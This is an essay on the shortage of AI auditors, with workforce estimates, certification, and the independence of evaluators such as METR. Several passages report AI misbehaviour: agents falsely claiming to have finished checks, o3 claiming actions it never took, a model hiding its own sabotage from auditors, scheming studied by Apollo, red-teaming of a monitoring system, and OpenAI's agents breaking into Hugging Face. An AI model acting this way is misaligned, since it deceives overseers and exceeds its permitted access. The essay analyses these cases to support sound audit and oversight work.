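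Brundage and colleagues suggest that a large professional services firm could subcontract to specialist AI assessors or form a consortium with them. One lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit. They would also let people who recently left a frontier company work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question, because banning them for long could leave too few experts.

A hired expert is enough when the question has clear limits. A biologist who knows nothing else about the audit can grade 200 of a model's answers for how much they would help someone make a weapon. Deciding what the audit should cover and combining its findings are harder to delegate. For example, the biologist might report that 2% of the answers were dangerous, while a security firm reports that one group of customers can use the model without any monitoring. Each finding might look tolerable alone, but together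 they mean that someone in that group could keep asking until the model gave a dangerous answer, and nobody would notice. The lead auditor has to understand both reports well enough to recognize the combined risk.

An accountant in a consortium therefore can't just sign off on other people's work. Brundage and colleagues warn that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does everything. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings personally, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing would give them a strong reason to learn the subject or refuse the job.

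If an audit team lacks a skill it needs, the auditor can also disclose the gap. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an audit state how any missing expertise limits its conclusions. This is more honest than pretending to cover everything, but an audit of a frontier developer that left out biological risk because the team had no biologist would be of little use to anyone worried about that risk.

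### What technical evaluators lack

Research evaluators could learn a good deal from accountants about deciding what a measurement proves. Owotogbe and colleagues use the example of robustness, a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. A tester can add noise to photographs and measure how often an image classifier still labels them correctly. An auditor has to decide whether that kind and amount of noise match the developer's claim, whether the result meets a threshold set in advance, and whether it shows anything about how the classifier would perform in fog or poor lighting.

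Financial auditors make such judgements defensible partly by keeping a file of evidence that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what they did and why. AI evaluators often save their code and the model's answers, which can make their tests easier to repeat than an accountant's interviews, but they are less used to recording why they dropped a test or treated an odd result as an error. Brundage and colleagues also recommend registering the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, a practice taken from science.

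Materiality is less familiar to evaluators. In a financial audit, an error is material if it could change a reader's decision, so auditors can ignore a missing taxi receipt. Suppose an AI developer claims that its filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, but the auditor finds that it blocks 97%. Three times as many harmful requests get through as the developer claimed. That probably wouldn't matter if the requests were for mild insults, but it would if they were for help with a nerve agent. An evaluator can just report the 97%, whereas an auditor has to say whether the claim is materially false. Accountants can't apply their existing thresholds, because those are amounts of money. Brundage and colleagues found no agreement even on how large a change in a model's capabilities should require a new audit.

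Accounting firms also review the quality of their audits. In audits of listed companies, a senior auditor who did none of the work examines the main judgements before the firm signs the audit report. In a ten-person non-profit, everyone able to do this review may have worked on the audit.

Owotogbe and colleagues turned many of these habits into requirements. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74 and derived 43 requirements for a robustness audit, including documented procedures, an independent auditor, a defined scope, a mix of skills and training for each role. Practitioners then rated the requirements. About 81% of the ratings were favourable, and no requirement met wide opposition. One respondent warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering". Two others pointed out that the list omitted components from other companies, so the researchers added a 44th requirement to cover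 them.

Only a third of the respondents had taken part in an audit or assessment of robustness. The researchers invited 1,720 people they found through GitHub and LinkedIn, and kept 128 responses. Of the respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Their approval therefore shows that the requirements sound reasonable to people near the start of their careers. Nobody has yet tested whether an audit that follows all 44 requirements finds more problems than one that doesn't.

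### How people judge auditors today

Buyers of AI evaluations have little besides reputation to judge evaluators by. For *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Yang and colleagues interviewed ten experts from companies, non-profits and government bodies. Several said that people judge evaluators informally, from impressions of their past work. This can work while the field is small enough that everyone knows each other, but it gives new evaluators no way to show that they are competent and doesn't let outsiders check whether an evaluator's reputation is deserved.

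Published reports don't give readers much help. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on leading models from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators:

- 12 gave details of the evaluators' expertise, but only 3 described their background.
- 7 stated what resources they had, such as time, computing power and access to the model.
- 4 said whether the report had gone through peer review or another quality check.
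- 3 covered how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even these mostly discussed people hired for comparison with the model.
- None said what would make its findings out of date.

Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research or government institutes. Staufer and colleagues scored these seven higher than the developers' reports for describing their own limitations, with an average of 1.7 out of 2 against 1.1. But all seven scored zero for disclosing how the evaluators were selected and paid. Both kinds of disclosure are part of audit discipline, and outside evaluators were already fairly good at the first but had barely begun on the second.

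The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so a careful evaluation with a thin report can score poorly. One interviewee explained that evaluators sometimes lack time or assume that the technical details are enough to prove quality. Practice may also have improved since early 2025. Weaknesses in documentation and disclosure are easier to fix than an accountant's lack of research skill, because an evaluator can adopt an evidence file and a disclosure form without years of study.

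### Certificates for individual auditors

Several organisations offer personal credentials that a developer or regulator could ask for instead of relying on reputation.

ISACA, an association of IT auditors, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit or accounting qualification, such as ISACA's own certificate for information systems auditors. The multiple-choice exam covers AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and tools and techniques for auditing them. Of the three credentials here, this one best suits an accountant who wants to move into AI. Candidates don't have to test a model, so a holder may understand the purpose of red-teaming without having done any.

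The IAPP, originally an association of privacy professionals, offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate. Its exam is also multiple-choice and covers the basics of AI governance, the applicable laws and standards, and how to govern the development and use of AI. The certificate mainly suits people who run AI governance inside a company. They would know which records should exist, which helps with scoping an audit and checking governance. The exam leaves out most of the skills an auditor needs, including gathering evidence and forming an independent opinion.

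ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI systems, trains people to audit against them. It draws many of its criteria from laws such as the EU's data protection rules and AI Act, and words each one so that a system either meets it or doesn't. This approach makes auditors' conclusions more consistent and suits a hiring tool or a hospital system, where the law already specifies much of what to check. It helps less with questions that nobody knows how to reduce to yes or no, such as whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

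A team with these certificates would have much of the knowledge it needed to audit companies that use ordinary AI systems. At a frontier developer, the certificates would mostly help with governance records and parts of the scoping and the opinion. None of them shows that a person can design a capability test or break a safeguard. A developer that had to show its auditor's "demonstrated competence" under the Illinois act could truthfully list a team's certificates even if nobody on the team had ever tested a frontier model.

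Capable auditors have a commercial reason to want stricter certification. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a working auditor argues that a credible market protects those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. A certificate that is easy to get could make undercutting worse, since cheap firms and good ones would hold the same certificate. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme that would add specialist endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. A practical exam could go further by giving candidates a model with a planted flaw and a set of release records with one approval missing, then questioning them on their conclusions.

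## How large the shortage of auditors is

There are two shortages of AI auditors, and they need different remedies. Auditing frontier developers takes a small number of people with rare skills. Auditing ordinary AI systems takes many more people, but most of them could learn the work in a course or on the job.

A review from May 2026 illustrates the rarer skills that auditors need. METR (2026), an evaluation non-profit, examined Anthropic's case that the risks from automated AI research were under control, which relied partly on a survey of model use. Most trained auditors could have checked that Anthropic had carried out the survey and reported the answers correctly. But few people outside AI research could have judged, as METR did, that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR reached that conclusion partly because of the sample size and the way the survey framed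 its questions, and it also drew on its own earlier research into how badly calibrated people's answers to such surveys are.

### How many people frontier audits need

A rough estimate of the number of auditors needs only three inputs:

auditors needed = (audits per year × person-weeks per audit) ÷ usable weeks per auditor

Assume that the six companies that signed the White House accord each have one audit a year, as the Illinois law will require of the largest developers. Assume also that an auditor can spend 40 weeks a year on audits and needs the other 12 for holidays, illness, training and finding clients.

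Published assessments give some idea of how much work an audit takes. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. For a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, METR and Redwood Research each supplied one person for three weeks. Testing a single safeguard therefore took three to six person-weeks. A basic audit has to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, security and social harms, so at six person-weeks for each, it would take 24 person-weeks.

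Brundage and colleagues' price estimates provide a check on this figure. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year. The middle of that range, plus a quarter for overheads, puts the cost of a specialist at about $500,000 a year, or $12,500 per usable week. An AAL-1 audit at $300,000 would pay for 24 person-weeks, and an AAL-2 audit at $1 million would pay for 80. The AAL-1 result matches the earlier figure partly by luck, since both are rough, but it suggests that 24 is at least the right order of magnitude.

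| Scenario | Audits per year | Person-weeks per audit | Usable weeks | Auditors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 audits | 6 | 24 | 40 | 4 |
| AAL-2 audits (base case) | 6 | 80 | 40 | 12 |
| Twice as many developers | 12 | 80 | 40 | 24 |
| Twice the work per audit | 6 | 160 | 40 | 24 |
| Auditors spend half their time on research | 6 | 80 | 20 | 24 |
| All three changes to the base case | 12 | 160 | 20 | 96 |
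| AAL-3 audits, ten people at each developer all year | 6 | 400 | 40 | 60 |

Doubling any one assumption about the workload doubles the number of auditors needed, so the least certain assumptions matter most. The number of developers could easily double if Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, and several foreign companies also wanted audits. The work per audit is even less certain. The mirror team that Maurice Chiodo described to Krywko might need twenty specialists instead of eight, working for ten weeks. Each audit would then take 200 person-weeks, and the six audits would need 30 people.

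Brundage and colleagues also recommend extra reviews after major changes, such as a new release. If each developer released four major models a year and each review took six person-weeks, these reviews would add 144 person-weeks of work a year and require about four more auditors.

These averages don't account for timing. A team of eight that finishes an audit in ten weeks could do four a year, so two teams could cover all six developers. But the companies that signed the accord all have the same deadline for hiring an auditor, and the Illinois audits all start from the same date. If all six developers wanted their reports in the same three months, they would need six teams, or 48 people. Staggering the due dates would cut that to two teams, or 16 people.

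### How many people can do frontier audits

The frontier shortage is therefore dozens of people, which is large relative to the size of existing evaluators. METR, one of the best known, has only 35 staff, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Some work on operations and policy. If 24 were technical staff who could each spend 20 weeks a year on audits, they would have 480 person-weeks, exactly enough for six AAL-2 audits. They could then take on no other assessments, and no other firm would be available to check their work.

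They also wouldn't cover the whole subject, because METR concentrates on automated AI research and on models that act against their developers' wishes. An audit would still need specialists in biology and information security. METR's published list for March to early November 2026 includes eight assessments, all of work by Anthropic or OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it also studied Google and Meta for a report on four developers. Neither source mentions an assessment of xAI or Nvidia, which have also promised to hire auditors.

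Beth Barnes, METR's founder, says that its growth is limited by talent rather than money. METR's finances support this claim. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. At $500,000 per specialist, that would pay for 142 people for a year, four times its present staff, though METR also has to buy computing power. METR's *Progress Report* mentions "strong interest from candidates" and recruits from leading PhD programmes. Plenty of people want the job, so the difficulty is probably finding ones who can already do it.

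Many of the people who could audit AI safety work for the companies that need auditing. According to 金融界, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed a July 2026 open letter warning that AI might be outpacing human control. That is 37 times METR's staff. Not all of the signatories could do safety research, but the comparison gives some idea of where the expertise is.

Pay is part of the reason. An earlier METR advertisement for a research scientist offered $158,000 to $365,000. The bottom of the range has since risen by 81% and the top by 38%, though the jobs may not be identical. The current salaries can probably compete with the basic pay of many researchers at AI developers, but not with the shares that developers also give their staff, which may be worth more than the salary. A non-profit has no shares to give. A for-profit auditor could offer them, but in a far less valuable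 company.

### How many people ordinary audits need

The best count of people in the wider market comes from Britain. In DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the UK's technology ministry estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance and employed 12,572 people to do so. That would be plenty of auditors if they were all independent, but the largest group of suppliers consisted of AI developers:

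- 225 AI developers
- 182 diversified firms, which sell AI assurance alongside other services
- 84 specialised AI assurance companies
- 33 companies that use AI and check it in-house

The developers and specialised companies employed 96% of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people in the other two groups. DSIT did not publish a headcount for the specialised companies, but they produced £0.36 billion of the sector's £1.01 billion in economic output. If their output per person was average, they employed about 4,500 people. Britain therefore had perhaps 5,000 people in AI assurance outside the developers. Many of them probably sold software or advice, since DSIT counted both as assurance.

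The same formula gives an estimate of demand. Suppose 10,000 British organisations, somewhat more than the number of large businesses in the country, each have one AI system audited every year. Two people spend three weeks on each audit, and each auditor has 40 usable weeks:

10,000 × 6 ÷ 40 = 1,500 auditors

Doubling either the number of systems or the time per audit raises the number of auditors needed to 3,000, and doubling both raises it to 6,000. On the original assumptions, the US would need about 12,000 auditors because its economy is roughly eight times as large. This is a thousand times the base case for frontier developers.

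DSIT's figures imply a much larger gap. It put the difference between the market's turnover and possible spending at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. If each extra worker brought in £120,000 a year, Britain would need between 9,000 and 42,000 more people. But that spending includes tools and consultancy, and nobody has committed to it. DSIT also found that customers often didn't understand what assurance was for, and only 35% of the business leaders it surveyed were familiar with red-teaming. Firms can't employ auditors to serve customers who don't yet want audits, so the lower estimate is a better guide to how many auditors Britain could employ soon.

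Accounting firms could supply many of these people. The 1,500 auditors in the estimate equal about 0.4% of PwC's worldwide staff. However, the profession has trouble recruiting. The number of Americans graduating in accounting fell for years after the mid-2010s, although enrolment has begun to recover. A firm that moves experienced auditors to AI has to replace them on legally required financial audits. Because most companies can delay an audit of a chatbot but not of their accounts, the shortage of accountants will probably affect the price and timing of AI audits more than whether they happen.

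### What the UK found about skills

British assurance firms, especially small ones, told the government they struggled to hire and keep people with the right skills. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the lack of a clear route into the job. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, found that firms mostly trained auditors themselves, because outside courses were expensive and often of little practical use. Official descriptions of other occupations already included the skills, but none set out the combination that an AI auditor needs.

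This kind of shortage should be easier to fix. If the component skills exist in data science, internal audit and cybersecurity, a good course could combine them. The government planned to bring professional bodies together to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, and to certify or register individuals later. It thought an official regulator for the profession would be premature. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, aimed mainly at highly capable AI.

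Progress has been slow compared with progress in AI. BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, now leads the work on creating a profession, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* by the trade association techUK. The £11 million fund was due to open in spring 2026. techUK was still planning a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", according to its *One year on*. Trainees who wait for a recognised British qualification may therefore miss the first Illinois audits.

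### The bottleneck in medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation required more outside assessment than assessors could provide. It replaced older directives, asked manufacturers for more clinical evidence and made notified bodies reapply for the right to assess products. The number of notified bodies was already falling under the old directives, and Citeline's *More EU Notified Bodies Bite The Dust* predicted that the decline would continue under the new rules.

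Applications grew much faster than certificates:

| Date | Applications under the new regulation | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,661 | 180 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| 2023 | 14,539 | 4,873 |
| About 2025 | More than 28,000 | 12,177 |

The figures for 2020 and 2023 come from a survey reported by RAPS, an association for people who work in regulation. The October 2022 figures come from Citeline's *EU Notified Body MDR/IVDR Certificates Data*. The latest figures come from the certifier Normec, which describes all 28,000 applications as awaiting processing, although the difference between applications and certificates is about 15,800.

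By October 2022 the deadline looked impossible to meet. The consultancy Casus Consulting said about 23,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024. To replace them all in the remaining 19 months, notified bodies would have had to issue 1,100 a month. In 2024, their busiest year up to 2025, they issued about 470 a month, including those for diagnostic tests. At that rate, replacing the old certificates would have taken nearly four years. Some manufacturers would have dropped old products instead of renewing their certificates, but probably not enough to close the gap.

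In 2023 legislators postponed the deadlines so that devices would not disappear from hospitals. QbD Group (2025), another consultancy, gives the new dates as the end of 2027 for most of the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Meanwhile the supply of assessors was recovering. There were 39 notified bodies in April 2023. Citeline's *Commission Predicts 43 Notified Bodies Under MDR And 12 Under IVDR* reported that the Commission expected 43, and there are now 51.

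But the extension also removed the pressure on manufacturers to finish their applications. Many signed an agreement with a notified body and then held back their technical documents, an industry expert told RAPS. By March 2025, notified bodies were "screaming for work" and laying people off, according to a consultant quoted by RAPS (2025). The association Team-NB found that its members' assessment staff fell by 8% and their subcontractors by 21% over 2025 (Eglovitch, 2026, *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*). New assessors take 12 to 18 months to train, so the bodies can't quickly replace the people they lost.

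Assessors had too little work even with more than 15,000 applications outstanding, partly because they can't start work on an incomplete application. Team-NB reported that 65% of the files for devices lacked at least half the required information. QbD Group, a consultancy, nevertheless called the notified bodies "stretched thin" in December 2025. Both organisations have an interest in how people see the problem, since consultancies help manufacturers prepare and Team-NB wants changes to the rules. But the job losses are hard to explain if assessors were busy.

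The closest parallel is the EU's rules for high-risk AI, which rely on some of the same notified bodies and which legislators have already postponed once. Assessors who trained for the original date now have to find other work until the rules apply. AI developers could also be as unprepared as device manufacturers were. If a developer's release logs are incomplete, a team of eight specialists, who are already scarce, could spend weeks waiting for records and gather little evidence.

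The comparison with medical devices is weaker for frontier audits. The device rules covered thousands of manufacturers, while the accord covers six developers, so a few new teams could make a large difference. Medical assessors also had established methods to learn. A manufacturer without a certificate eventually has to stop selling its device, whereas a developer under the Illinois law faces a fine. A shortage of AI auditors is therefore more likely to lead to late or shallow audits than to keep products off the market, and the public would find such audits harder to notice.

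### Using AI to do the checking

If AI could do most of an auditor's work, the estimates above would be far too high. Evaluators already use it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning when it assessed the model. The AI read more text than any human team could have in the time available, caught many cases of cheating, and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

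The saving depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI cut the time for half of the work by 80% and didn't help with the rest, an 80-person-week audit would take 48 person-weeks, and the six audits would need about seven people instead of twelve. Brundage and colleagues also expect automation to lower costs, but they add that auditors may have to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving.

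AI is best suited to tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR found in early 2026 that agents could complete easily verified software projects that would take a person days or weeks, but were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or anticipating an adversary. Models have improved since, but matching 200 releases to their safety reviews is easy to verify, while working out how a developer might have hidden a weak test requires anticipating an adversary. Automation will therefore probably reduce the shortage of auditors more in ordinary audits, which involve more routine checks, than in audits of frontier developers.

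An AI assistant can also claim to have done work that it hasn't. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. An agent told to check 5,000 records might check 500 and report that all 5,000 were fine. The auditor can guard against this by planting errors among the records. If the agent finds all 60 planted errors, then by the rule of three it probably misses fewer than about 5% of similar errors.

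The risk is greater when the auditor uses a model made by the company under audit. If an auditor asks a developer's model to search its own test transcripts for signs of sabotage, the model may fail to recognise its own faults. If it has learned to hide misbehaviour, it may also hide the sabotage. The developer could also see the auditor's questions and change the model during the audit without telling the auditor.

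Avoiding this is hard because the most capable models come from the companies that need auditing. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. An auditor could use a rival's model, but the developer is unlikely to want its secrets sent to a competitor. Running an open-weight model on the auditor's own computers solves the confidentiality problem, but the model would be a weaker assistant. For important findings, the auditor could run two unrelated models and have a person examine every disagreement and a sample of the agreements.

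### Training people quickly

Universities are the most obvious source of new auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra training for academics, from graduate students to professors, because they have many of the technical skills and might welcome the income. People without full accreditation could do part of an audit, such as a technical analysis, while they learn the rest. For ordinary audits, a data scientist who already tests models for bias may need only a few months to learn how to handle evidence and write an audit opinion.

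Frontier auditors will probably take longer to train. If training takes 12 to 18 months, as it does for a medical device assessor, someone who starts in January 2027 will be ready between January and July 2028, when the first Illinois audits may already be under way. The experienced people who would have to teach them are also the ones the audits need most.

Suppose there are 30 experienced frontier auditors and each trains one newcomer every 18 months. After three years there would be 120, more than enough for every scenario in the table. But if a third of the whole group left for better-paid jobs at the end of each 18-month period, there would be only 53. Keeping trained auditors matters about as much as training them, so even when there are no new specialists to hire, money could still help keep the current ones.

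### Waiting for mandates to create supply

Economists would expect a legal duty to hire auditors to attract people into auditing, and some evidence supports this. The number of notified bodies for medical devices rose from 39 to 51 once manufacturers had to use them. The number of specialised AI assurance companies counted in Britain rose from 17 to 84 in about two years even without a mandate, though a more thorough search may explain part of that increase.

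The medical case also shows the weakness of the argument, because supply arrived years after the law required it and then shrank when legislators moved the deadline. A training programme for AI auditors would face the same risk if Illinois postponed its audits or a federal law replaced them. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring small audits from a fixed date and expanding them as more auditors qualify, instead of setting an ambitious requirement and then delaying it.

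A mandate can also produce firms that call themselves auditors faster than competent ones, particularly where the law has no detailed test of competence. Even the best firms may refuse to audit the systems with the highest risks. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors usually have far less money than developers and could face lawsuits out of proportion to their fees, so refusing may be rational. They recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, as long as it doesn't leave both the auditor and the developer free of liability.

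## Non-profit, public and industry-run evaluators as a source of auditors

The people best able to evaluate frontier models already do so, mostly at small non-profits, government institutes or the developers themselves. They have research skills that accounting firms and certifiers lack. But their organisations exist to study AI, and turning one into an audit firm would change its daily work and whom it answers to.

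### METR, Apollo Research and Transluce

METR, the best known of the non-profits, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which the researcher Paul Christiano founded. It became independent in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. It is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from frontier companies and their employees. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a database of non-profits, puts METR's 2025 operating budget at $8.2 million. The $71 million METR recently raised would last more than eight years at that rate, but it expects to spend faster. Beth Barnes says METR has to compete with developers for staff because only people close to frontier research can assess the developers' increasingly complex safety arguments.

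METR has had more access than most outsiders. In 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. In October six of its employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR lists 25 technical staff, so the work at Anthropic may be occupying about a quarter of them. Placing six people at each of the six companies in the White House accord would require 36.

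Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Together, the three cover much of what an audit team needs, but someone would still have to combine their findings into one conclusion about the company.

Apollo Research began in London in 2023 under a non-profit sponsor. It specialises in scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, and Anthropic published the advice. Few auditors deliver findings this blunt, though Apollo was applying its own judgement and not a published standard. That year it also helped OpenAI develop a training method to reduce scheming. If Apollo later audited OpenAI's defences against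 scheming, it would partly be checking its own work, which independence rules forbid accountants to do.

Transluce, the non-profit laboratory that measured how models respond to different users, is closer to a toolmaker. Its software Docent helps people search long records of what AI agents have done. Transluce also tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 and found that the model often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken. An audit firm could buy Transluce's tools or hire it to answer one technical question without Transluce having to change.

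None of the three appears to have given a formal opinion on whether a developer meets an outside standard.

### How close METR has come to an audit

METR has come closest, in two documents about Anthropic that it published on 5 November 2026. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is a measurement, not what an accountant would call an opinion. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate.

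The second document does apply a criterion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An Illinois auditor will have to reach the same kind of conclusion about a developer's own framework. A finding of "plausible" would be awkward in a legal audit, because the state needs to know whether the company complied. The threshold may be as much at fault as the review, since evaluators can rarely give a firm answer when the criterion is vague.

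Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews. That is 27.5 person-weeks on essentially one subject. At $12,500 per person-week, the labour would cost about $340,000, more than the lowest price Brundage and colleagues give for a whole AAL-1 audit. An audit covering four subjects in this depth would take 110 person-weeks. Six such audits a year would need about 17 auditors, compared with 12 at the AAL-2 price.

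Readers can't check much of the result. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Investors also rely on a financial auditor's opinion without seeing the working papers, but a regulator can inspect those papers and punish the auditor for poor work, whereas nobody has that power over METR.

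METR's terms also vary between reviews. For a lighter review published in October, METR's staff read only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Even an unused veto is a problem for an auditor, because the public sees only the reviews that the company allowed.

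### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They published their findings four weeks after they first arrived, and few accounting firms could have done the same work even with more time.

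The investigators also behaved in some ways like auditors. After a first visit of two days, they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together and pointed out that the records were incomplete, much as an accountant would check whether a log lists every release. OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with these problems.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. That is within the price range of an entire AAL-1 audit, so a firm that had to buy its own computing would need to charge far more than its labour cost. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

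OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes were out of scope, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done but could not say whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. The accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator to assess the second point, whether controls are "operating as intended".

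METR openly acknowledged that its investigators knew a difficult experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would not have to worry about being invited back. The Decoder reported that, shortly before its staff arrived at OpenAI, METR had called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. That would give evaluators steadier work than occasional invitations.

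### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also object to the evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters have funded much of the research on AI catastrophe.

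Curi gives two examples from METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That timing reasonably addresses the concern about the investigation, but it leaves open whether the same investigator could work on an audit of OpenAI now.

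METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if accountants' independence rules applied. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The point about authority holds for any voluntary arrangement, so a Big Four firm in METR's place would have no more.

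*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a broader criticism of the network around METR. It traces the funding and staff of the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind September's open letter. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. For example, the chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight used to work at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a hypothetical "Cleaner Futures" institute with similar ties to BP and Shell.

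Friends and future employers at a developer might make an evaluator lenient, while donors who fear catastrophe might make it alarmist. METR's published work doesn't lean consistently either way. In May it told Anthropic that a risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it agreed that the overall risk was low. This is some evidence of independent judgement, but published conclusions don't show which questions an evaluator decided not to ask.

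The forum has its own standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that the standard's employment check doesn't cover recent jobs at the developer, past consulting or pending job offers. He adds that the standard can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage, which is similar to the pressure METR described at OpenAI. Rules could close the employment gaps fairly easily, but developers will have this leverage as long as they decide who gets access.

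Excluding everyone with ties to the developers would leave very few candidates. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that former employees of the developers are well suited to evaluating models. Businesses outside this community, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen, also evaluate AI for their clients. They have fewer friends at the developers, but they would have to show that they know as much about frontier models as people in the research community do.

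### AVERI, which designs audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a US non-profit think tank. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI and led the proposal for the four AI Assurance Levels, co-founded it in 2025. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that it is "not trying to be the auditors exactly". It plans some pilot audits to show that the work is possible, and would leave regular auditing to others.

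AVERI mostly works on what future auditors will need. Its staff helped write AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". He wants a more detailed standard that would specify, for example, when auditors may see information about training. One AVERI researcher, Sean McGregor, has released BenchRisk, a method for scoring the quality of AI tests. An auditor could use it to judge a developer's confidential tests and publish the score without revealing the tests. Brundage also proposes a body to inspect AI auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of listed US companies.

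AVERI's donors include several foundations, the start-up AIUC, and some current and former employees of frontier companies, though no executives. No donor provides more than half of its funding. METR would refuse the donations from current employees. AIUC sells certification, so it would gain from a larger market for audits. These interests matter less for a think tank that publishes its reasoning than they would for a firm whose conclusions people had to take on trust.

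### Government institutes as testers and training grounds

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for governments. The UK institute was founded in 2023 and has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both usually test new models by agreement with the developers, and they specialise in risks about which governments have secret knowledge, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

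Neither is likely to become a commercial auditor. A government department that sold audit opinions to companies it may later regulate would have a conflict of interest, and the British institute has said it does not aim to declare any system safe. Its tests also do not cover most of what an auditor would examine inside a company, such as who approved a release.

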